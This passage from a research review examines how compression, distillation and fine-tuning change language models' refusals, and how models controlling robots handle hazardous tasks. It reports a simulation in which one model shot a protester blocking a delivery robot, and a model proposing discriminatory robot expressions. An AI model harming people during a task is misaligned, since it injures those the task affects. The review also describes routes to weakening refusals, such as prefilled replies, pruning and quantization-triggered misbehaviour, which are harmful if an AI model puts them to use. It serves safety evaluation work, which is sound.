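The models rarely refused dangerous physical tasks either. In RoboHarm, a test from September 2026, researchers put three models in control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to do five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. Refusals are even harder to measure in a model like On-Device 2, which outputs only movements. If the arm stays still, a tester can't easily tell whether the model declined the task or failed at it.

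Some content risks can also appear in a robot's physical behavior when a language model directs it. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes a study in which one language model proposed that a robot show disgust on its face toward people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. Rumaisa Azeem, one of the researchers, wants AI that directs robots around vulnerable people to meet standards "at least as high as those for a new medical device" (quoted in Lindahl, 2025).

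Supporters of the system view can reply that engineers already know how to make machines safer without relying on a model's judgement. They can cap an arm's force, slow it down near people or keep knives out of its reach, and these limits hold for every build. Popular AI draws a similar conclusion from RoboHarm. But *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) points out that the same forceful action can help or harm depending on the context. Pushing hard on someone's chest can save a person whose heart has stopped but injure one whose heart is beating, so a force limit that prevents the injury can also prevent the rescue. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for layers of safeguards that take the context into account.

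### When the task changes

Giving a robot a narrow assignment doesn't restrict what it can do while carrying it out. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), five models controlled a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. The robot's only job was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs. Three of the other models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, never shot anyone.

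Both sides can use this result. Removing the gun would have prevented every shooting, whichever model was in control. But given the same robot, tools and task, some models shot people and others didn't, so a safety assessment that ignored the choice of model would have missed a large difference.

Owners can also change the task themselves. According to Parada, a developer can adapt On-Device 2 to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This is a selling point, but it also makes it easy to move the model beyond the conditions Google tested. A supporter of the system view would say that a new robot or task creates a new system, which needs its own assessment, much as the FDA requires a new submission for a change outside the approved plan. That works if someone tracks the changes. Google can ask its selected testers what they are doing with the model, but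 nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded an open model.

### Evidence about the parts

The safety of the whole system still depends on how well each part works. Its failure rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, multiplied by the share of those that the model answers. Suppose the pharmacy adds a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests, and each model answers the missed requests as often as it answers harmful requests in general. The parent, which answers 8%, would then fail on 0.8% of all harmful requests, and the 4-bit copy, which answers 15%, would fail on 1.5%. The filter makes both much safer, but compression still nearly doubles the number of harmful answers.

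The requests that the filter misses may also be the hardest for the model to refuse. If the filter mostly lets through cleverly disguised requests, the 4-bit copy might answer 60% of them, and the system would fail on 6%. The pharmacy can find this out only by testing the filter and the model together. Google DeepMind compares its safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. But a robot's control model and its reasoning model may use the same camera, and glare could blind both at once. A mechanical limit on force would still work because it doesn't depend on the camera.

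Safety also depends on how the parts are connected. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept all of SAFESHIELD's prompt checks running but no longer let a rejection end the request. The checks made and recorded the same decisions, but the share of harmful requests the system blocked fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

To argue that a system using On-Device 2 is safe, a buyer would therefore need the collision rate on their own robot, the share of unsafe instructions that their reasoning model lets through, and evidence that the force limit still works when both models fail. Google's card includes none of this. Google could publish collision rates for the robots it has tested, but only the buyer can test the finished system.

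## Whether quantization and pruning change what a model refuses

A filter can stop many harmful requests, but the model still has to refuse the ones that get through. In experiments on small open models, some 4-bit copies refused far less often than their originals, even when they answered ordinary questions just as well. Others refused more often, while 8-bit copies changed very little.

### Builds that kept their quality but refused less

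*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a compressed model's good quality can justify skipping the safety tests. The study compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. Kadadekar tested them in a range of GGUF formats, down to about 2 bits, and added eleven 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ.

The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer. Kadadekar looked for builds that lost no more than 2 points of quality but at least 10 points of refusal. Nine builds qualified, and another missed the quality limit by about 0.1 points.

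| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S (about 3 bits) | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
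| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (about 2 bits) | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A company that checked only quality might have approved all ten. Seven of the ten are AWQ or GPTQ copies, and the study had only eleven of those. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, declined in quality and also refused less often, so a quality check would have caught them.

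Across the formats Kadadekar tested, output quality (measured by BERTScore) and refusal rate tended to rise and fall together in three models and to move in opposite directions in the other three. This supports the earlier point that a developer can't infer how often a copy refuses from how capable it is.

The changes in the table come from a score based on the wording of each reply. Kadadekar also had a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, label the replies. By its labels, the largest change in any build was 57 points, and no Q4_K_M build changed by more than 3. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with Gemma on about 90% of them. None of the ten builds changed category. However, the two kinds of score can differ widely. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, the refusal rate based on wording was 65 points away from the judge's.

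Rounding may not explain all of the AWQ and GPTQ results. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B both scored about 8 points higher on quality than the original, which is unusual for compressed models. The originals appear to have been among the GGUF files, which ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in other software. If so, differences in the software, or in how each program formats a prompt, could account for part of the change. Someone who switched from the original to an AWQ or GPTQ copy would still get a model that refuses less, but less aggressive rounding might not restore the refusals.

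### Copies that barely changed or refused more

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found much less cause for concern. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using GPTQ for 8-bit and AWQ for 4-bit quantization. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attacks on the 4-bit copy succeeded no more often than attacks on the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

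SmolLM3-3B was also the weakest of the nine models before compression. Prasad and Pal therefore suggest that ordinary quantization can be reasonable for a model that already refuses reliably. This is plausible, since compression could undo more refusals in a model that only just refuses many requests, but the suggestion depends heavily on one model.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared quantization methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* and found that the safest method depends on the model. By Kaya's count, their audit covers 66 quantized variants. For one test, they collected 1,067 questions that a model would probably decline on ethical grounds. A judge model labelled the replies, and its labels matched those of human experts 92% of the time. The table gives the share of safe replies from two of the models at 4 bits.

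| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK (leaves the most influential weights unrounded) | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# (rounds weights in groups) | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest of the three methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Copies with more bits weren't always safer. A 2-bit copy of Llama made with a fourth method, AQLM, gave safe replies 89.0% of the time, a higher rate than QUIP# had at 4 bits.

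The difficulty of the questions also mattered. AWQ lowered Llama's safety score by only 0.6 points on an older, easier set, compared with 3.6 points on the new one. A model that refuses an obviously harmful request by a wide margin can lose some of that margin and still refuse, so a test of obvious requests may show no change.

Averages across models can also hide large changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models wrongly refused an average of 18.6% of 250 harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But at 4 bits, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper reports no significant change in any model at 8 bits.

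### Three models tested in pairs

Kaya investigated why the results conflict, giving the same prompts to an original model and its copy in each comparison. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

In one test, the models received 400 harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks and wrote their replies from the first word. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the requests, and the standard 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the copy complied on 13. If quantization had no overall effect, those 67 prompts should split about evenly. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

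This result doesn't fit Prasad and Pal's suggestion very well. The original Llama complied with nearly half of the disguised requests, so its refusals were weak, but rounding made it comply less.

Kaya also gave the 4-bit Llama harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the original, though the two models refused plain harmless requests about equally often. The 4-bit model seems to have become more likely to refuse requests in that style, which would be a nuisance for a novelist who asks for help with an elaborate fictional scene. It did not become better at recognising harm. Kaya treats this comparison as exploratory.

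4-bit Qwen2.5-3B changed only in the setting where Kaya wrote the start of a compliant reply. Harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to the judge model's labels and by 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) according to Kaya's own labels. It is fairly clear that harmful replies increased, but not by how much.

Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting. On an initial set of 200 disguised requests, its 4-bit copy had complied 10 percentage points more often than the original, and an auditor who stopped there would have reported a large loss of safety. On the 400 new requests, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

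### Testing the size and the pattern of the rounding error

Rounding a model's weights could change its refusals for two simple reasons. Refusals could be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as the rounding pushes a given model in the same direction. Or the effect could depend on which weights the rounding moves up and which it moves down. Kaya built several altered versions of the models to tell these explanations apart.

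Kaya first checked 8-bit copies, whose errors are tiny. They still gave different text from the originals for most prompts. In the test with pre-written openings, only 8% of replies from the Qwen2.5-3B copy matched the original's word for word, compared with 35% for Llama. But the overall rates hardly changed. The check therefore measured how much individual replies change when nothing important has happened to the model.

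For the other checks, let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, which is the 4-bit weights minus the original ones. Kaya built models with weights

W + aE

for different values of a. Take the weight of 0.12 from the earlier example, which rounds to 0.10, so its error is −0.02. With a = 1 the weight is 0.10, as in the real 4-bit copy. With a = ½ it is 0.11, with a = 2 it is 0.08, and with a = −1 it is 0.14. The last of these reverses the error, so the weight moves just as far but in the opposite direction.

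Kaya also made six versions with random errors of the same overall size as the real ones, three by shuffling the real errors within small groups of weights and three by using random noise. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies for each model in the setting where its 4-bit copy had changed.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests (points) |
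|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors had an average effect close to zero, and reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect. This suggests that the size of the error isn't all that matters. If it were, both the random and the reversed errors would have had about the same effect as the real ones. Neither reversed result is statistically significant by itself, but each is clearly different from the result for the real copy.

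A standard approximation for small changes shows why this would happen:

change in rate ≈ a × Σ gᵢEᵢ

Eᵢ is the error in weight i, and gᵢ is how much the rate of harmful replies rises for a small increase in that weight. Suppose there are only two weights, with g equal to 3 and −2 and errors of 0.02 and −0.01. The sum is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. If the two errors swap places, their overall size is the same, but the sum becomes −0.03 − 0.04 = −0.07. With billions of weights, random errors sometimes raise the rate and sometimes lower it. Doubling or reversing one particular error doubles or reverses its effect. Kaya's results for half, full and double errors are close to a straight line, as the approximation predicts.

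The evidence is less tidy for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya split each effect into a part that reverses with the error and a part that doesn't:

- reversing part = (real − reversed) ÷ 2
- remaining part = (real + reversed) ÷ 2

For Llama these are −7.0 and −3.3 points, so up to a third of the drop could be a general effect of changing the model's weights. The three shuffled versions of Llama also all complied less, by 4.8 points on average, while the versions with random noise did not. The MXFP4 copy of Llama complied 16.0 points less, although its rounding errors are almost unrelated to those of the standard copy. The specific pattern of the error appears to explain most of the change in Llama, but Llama may also tend to become more cautious when its weights change.

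Quality checks can miss changes in what a model refuses. Kaya's half-size version of Llama predicted the original's harmless replies almost exactly as well as the original did, with a loss of 0.005 in log-likelihood per token, but its rate of compliance with disguised requests was 5.8 percentage points lower. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B lost more likelihood than any other working copy of that model, but its rate of harmful replies hardly changed.

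### Why the experiments disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got very different results. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ copy refused 22.7 percentage points less often than the original, and the GPTQ copy 20.9 points less often. In Kaya's study, the AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with requests 5.2 points less often.

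The copies share a method and a number of bits, but Kadadekar and Kaya made them with different software. Kaya calibrated with 128 short passages of the software's default text, and other programs may use other passages. If the pattern of rounding errors determines what happens to refusals, we have no reason to expect two such copies to behave alike.

Kaya measured how similar different methods' errors are, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. For Llama-3.2-3B, the typical similarity between GPTQ and plain rounding was 0.32. Two methods that store weights in the same format can therefore change the model in largely different ways.

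The two studies also used different prompts, and Kaya's results show that this matters. Qwen2.5-3B changed only when someone else began its reply, and Llama changed only when it began its own. Testing just one of these settings would have made one of the models seem unaffected.

Scoring adds more disagreement because keyword searches, judge models and people don't always agree on what counts as a refusal, especially when a reply begins with a warning and then gives the harmful answer. Most of the labels in these studies come from judge models. Kaya's human labels all come from the author, and Kaya's main judge was a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B. Individual labels are also unstable, as a later section discusses.

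The studies do agree about two formats, 8-bit and Q4_K_M. In Kadadekar's tests, no copy in either format changed its judged refusal rate by more than 3 points. Kaya found no significant change in either of the two models tested in Q4_K_M or, after correcting for multiple tests, in any 8-bit copy. This is moderately good evidence for choosing those formats when possible. However, Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after considering all the safety results, and refusal tests can miss the bias that Ferrara found in long answers.

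Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. An 8-bit copy of the 8-billion-weight model doesn't fit on the example phone, so the designer would have to choose a smaller model or accept 4 bits and test the result.

### How rounding could change a refusal

Each token a model writes affects the ones that follow, so a model that opens its reply with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens by agreeing to help tends to continue helping. Kaya cites work by Qi and colleagues (2025) showing that a chat model's refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of its reply.

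Kaya's figures show how strongly a model's refusals depend on the way its reply begins. The original Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 6.4% of plain harmful requests when it wrote the whole reply, and to 29.0% when Kaya supplied just the first two tokens of a compliant reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. So if rounding changes the first few words of a reply, it can change the entire answer, even though the model's knowledge and writing ability stay the same.

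Kadadekar's results fit this explanation. The builds that lost the most refusals also tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share of refusals was 34 percentage points lower than in the original. A later section covers the screening score Kadadekar developed from such changes.

Researchers can also look for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers that represent a request inside the network. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations. Roughly, the further a request moves the activations along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. Removing the direction from a model makes it refuse much less. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered in this way and found that 63% of its replies were safe, compared with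 93% for the original. None of their quantized copies of the original showed nearly as large a drop.

Quantization mostly preserves this direction. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction in each AWQ and GPTQ copy with the one in the original. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 every time, which means the two directions were less than about 14 degrees apart. The similarity was no lower in the copies that had lost many refusals than in the others.

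The direction can stay the same while a request moves the model less far along it. This distance is the projection

p = h · r

where h is the list of activations and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Kaya measured p at the point where each model was about to write. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, it fell by 0.80 in the setting where harmful replies became more common. In the 4-bit copy of Llama, it rose by 0.13 in the setting where the model complied less. Both changes are in the expected direction.

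But the projection doesn't predict behaviour very well. On the disguised requests, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's projection fell further, by 1.42, but its compliance didn't change significantly. One of the random errors lowered the projection by 0.66 without making the model more compliant. The version of Llama with twice the rounding error had the largest drop in compliance, but its projection moved in the opposite direction to the one expected.

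One possible reason is that a change in p matters only for requests close to the point where the model switches between refusing and complying. A small fall in p could change many answers if many requests sit near that point, but even a large fall may change none if the model refuses nearly everything by a wide margin. Kaya describes two studies from 2026 that support this idea. Razan and Shivam found that the refusals that broke were the ones a model held most weakly at full precision, and Wu and colleagues found that quantization shrinks the margins of a model's decisions. This explanation is only partial, because it doesn't show why rounding moves one model towards refusing and another away from it.

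### Pruning and the weights behind refusals

Refusal may also depend on a fairly small part of the network. Wei and colleagues studied this in a 2024 paper on the brittleness of safety training by pruning models and making other limited changes to their weights. Kadadekar cites the paper along with other research suggesting that sparse or structured parts of a model carry its safety behaviour. If so, a compression method could badly damage refusals while leaving most other abilities intact.

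Kadadekar looked for this in the quantized copies by finding the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests. Rounding errors were about 1.4 times as large in these neurons as in the others. But this was just as true of the copies that kept their refusals, so the larger errors can't explain why only some copies lost them.

Pruning is a more direct test because it removes weights entirely. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They removed half the weights with each of two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, which both use sample text to choose the weights to remove. In some copies they could remove any weights, and in others they followed the 2:4 pattern described earlier. The table gives each copy's score for refusing requests to misuse the model.

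| Copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 87.3% | 89.6% |
| Wanda, any weights | 77.9% | 85.9% |
| SparseGPT, any weights | 80.1% | 81.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 59.5% | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68.3% | 79.4% |

Quantization hardly affected these scores, but pruning lowered all of them. The 2:4 pattern lowered them much more in Llama than in Qwen. Two copies of Llama that Nvidia had pruned and then trained by distillation scored only about 36%, although they kept more than 90% of the original's performance on knowledge tests.

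Pruning also damaged other abilities. Llama solved 76.8% of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning, 19.5% after Wanda removed half its weights without a fixed pattern, and 4.4% after Wanda used the 2:4 pattern. A company would probably notice this and not release the model. A copy like the distilled ones is more dangerous because it does well on common knowledge tests but has lost most of its refusals.

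Combining several safety tests into one score can hide a drop in refusals of misuse. Von Rad and colleagues averaged scores for refusing misuse, resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless questions, each as a percentage of the original model's score. The copy of Llama pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern got 95.7 out of 100, although its score for refusing misuse had fallen by 27 points. The drop was partly offset because the model answered more harmless questions, which happens when a model refuses less in general.

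This study's jailbreak results call for more caution. The reported fall from 87% to 37% for Llama's GPTQ copy would be alarming if correct. But when von Rad and colleagues checked the automatic judge against human labels, it was right on only about 62% of the jailbreak replies they sampled. Several scores are also identical to two decimal places across different models and tests, which may indicate an error in the data. The judge was right on all 13 misuse replies they checked, so the misuse results are somewhat more reliable.

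Across all the copies, von Rad and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much performance a copy kept and how much safety it kept. This agrees with Kadadekar's result, even though the two studies mostly used different tests.

The choice of sample text could help protect refusals during pruning. Wanda and SparseGPT normally use ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues gave SparseGPT mathematics and science problems instead, the pruned Llama's score on the mathematics test rose from 36.9% to 55.0%. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the sample might preserve refusals in the same way, but von Rad and colleagues didn't try it. Changing the sample may not work for quantization, where reasoning problems brought no clear benefit and lowered the score of Qwen's AWQ copy on a common-sense test from 79.6% to 54.7%. Other researchers repair the quantized copy afterwards,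 as in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*.

### Larger models and commercial builds

Kaya's models had 3 to 4 billion weights, and the largest in Kadadekar's study had about 7 billion. Compression may affect larger models less. Von Rad and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered Qwen3's mathematics score from 41.3% to 34.2% in the 0.6-billion-weight version, but only from 89.3% to 86.7% in the 14-billion-weight version. They didn't test whether refusals also change less in larger models, and both they and Kadadekar found that ordinary performance is a poor guide to refusals.

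The experiments also mostly used short exchanges in English. In Kaya's main tests, the model always picked its most likely next word, whereas most chat apps add some randomness. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone could build a model to pass its tests at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

Few of the results apply directly to the compressed models that large companies ship. Apple's phone models and Google's mobile copies of Gemma 4 went through quantization-aware training, which none of the main experiments covered. That training could restore refusals weakened by rounding, or weaken them further. Apple and Google could show how compression affects refusals in their own models by testing each one on the same harmful and harmless prompts before and after compression and publishing the refusal rates.

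## Whether distillation, fine-tuning and shorter reasoning pass on safety behaviour

Quantization changes each weight only slightly, while distillation and fine-tuning can change the weights in whatever way lowers the error on the training examples. If none of those examples contains a harmful request, training can weaken refusals without raising that error. Shortening the reasoning removes steps that the original model took before it answered, even if the weights stay the same.

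The difference can be seen even in ordinary abilities. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, measured how well compressed models predicted correct answers. Quantization did a lot of damage at 3 bits but little at 4 bits or more. Distillation could help or harm the same student model, depending on the training data. With about 200,000 tokens of training, three small Gemma models got worse at answering questions when the data repeated a small set of examples about twelve times, but improved when it contained nine times as many different examples. The label "distilled" is therefore an even less reliable guide to a model's behaviour than "4-bit".

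### What a student learns from harmless examples

As explained earlier, a student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training texts, so harmless prompts give it no refusals to imitate.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested this with three teacher-student pairs, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The students had already had safety training. The distillation data was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with written answers. The loss weighted those answers and the teacher's probabilities equally.

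The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where distillation did the most damage. The chat format surrounds each message with special markers, as in a normal conversation, and the plain format leaves them out. All the final tests used the chat format.

| Student (test) | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
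|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (HarmBench) | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B (SORRY-Bench) | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (HarmBench) | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

The teacher model gave the student models no real protection. Gemma and Qwen complied with harmful requests about as often as they did after training on the written answers alone, and Llama complied more often. Other tests showed smaller changes. On AdvBench, which uses more direct requests, Llama's compliance rate rose only from 3.0% to 5.0%.

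The plain format did less damage, but the students also improved less at following instructions. When the teacher and student used different formats, the Llama student's rate stayed between 11% and 14%. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most. In their figures, however, the damage seems to come more from the two formats matching, since a student in chat format also stayed close to its original rate when its teacher used plain text.

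A student model can learn to refuse if its training targets refusal. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. The students picked up its safety behaviour, but they didn't refuse the 805 harmless instructions in a separate test. Distillation therefore doesn't have to cause the heavy loss of refusals seen in Nvidia's distilled copies of Llama, described in the previous section.

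### Traits and abilities that the training text doesn't show

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discards any output that contains anything other than numbers. A second copy of the same model, the student, then trains on the numbers. After training, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

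Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. Their students used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains low-rank adapters like Apple's and adds them to the original weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

A and B are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. Traits transferred best at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

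Weakened refusal may spread in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed the refusal direction in two teachers by different amounts. They had each teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with.

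| Suppression in the teacher | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

At the strongest setting, the altered Qwen teacher complied with 88 more requests than before, and its student complied with 54 more than the student of the unaltered teacher. Training on harmless answers therefore passed on about 61% of the teacher's increase. Llama students were resistant to this effect until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals.

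This is good evidence that screening training text for harmful content isn't enough, but weaker evidence about commercial distillation. The students were trained with LoRA at rank 16, so Nief and colleagues' results leave open whether full training would pass on as much. Teacher and student also began as the same model, whereas companies usually distil a large model into a smaller one. König and colleagues note that the effect may not occur between models with fundamentally different designs.

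Developers sometimes want a student model not to inherit one of its teacher's abilities. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing a dangerous ability, but a few steps of fine-tuning often bring it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) taught a small model English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and then distilled this model into a student with random starting weights. The student kept the English but learned Korean much more slowly than its teacher relearned it, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

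Another of their experiments shows why the starting weights matter. They trained the bilingual model to match an English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly because its weights retained traces of the language, while a randomly initialized student trained to produce the same outputs relearned it more slowly. In this respect, a small model trained from scratch can be safer than a quantized copy, which keeps whatever remains in the original model's weights.

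Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the suppressed model's weights and then repairing the model by distillation. At the method's strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. Most of the experiments used very small models, but the method also made unlearning more durable on a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

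### Calibrated uncertainty

One part of honesty that researchers can measure is calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice mathematics problems, the teacher model was 74.5% confident on average but right only 44.7% of the time. Its student learned the overconfidence but was less accurate, with 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy.

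The teacher's internal activations contained better information than its answers. A small network that took them as input was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate, and a student that learned from this network was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used another specialised method, training students to reproduce their teacher's uncertainty. These students came close to the teacher's calibration on text-classification tasks and sometimes beat it.

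A small model with well-calibrated confidence could pass difficult questions to a larger one. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, proposes this arrangement, partly because ordinary distillation doesn't necessarily transfer calibration. The arrangement needs a network connection, which a robot or phone may not have. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration as largely untested for small models that carry out long tasks. Small mistakes can lead such a model into situations that its teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's confidence is a poor guide.

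### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Benign fine-tuning can still weaken refusal in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They counted refusal as weakened if a version complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model.

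Most of the versions were fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,600 examples. For the seven main models, there were 21 such versions per dataset. Training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, training on Dolly in 18, and training on a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems weakened it in only 3, all based on the same model, and medical exam questions in none. Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for help robbing a bank with a numbered plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the mathematics problems.

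Changing only the random seed used in training, which affects details such as the order of the examples, changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A company that retrains its model with the same data and settings therefore can't assume that its earlier refusal test results still apply.

The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but some acted on the difference less often. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two kinds of request as well as before, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply began, the separation had fallen to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. *Benign Fine-Tuning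 Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process speech and other sounds.

Studies disagree about whether training on narrow tasks weakens safety, which matters most for specialised products. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on mathematics or medicine. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after training on the same mathematics problems. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of attacks on the slightly older Llama 3 8B succeeded after such training.

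The amount of training may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues used 7,168 problems instead of 1,600 and adjusted more parts of the network. They also found that a learning rate ten times higher damaged safety more but usually improved task performance, which gives a company a reason to choose it. By contrast, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that after training on tasks with checkable answers, only the smallest of four models, with 1 billion weights, became more harmful on average, and one of the others became safer.

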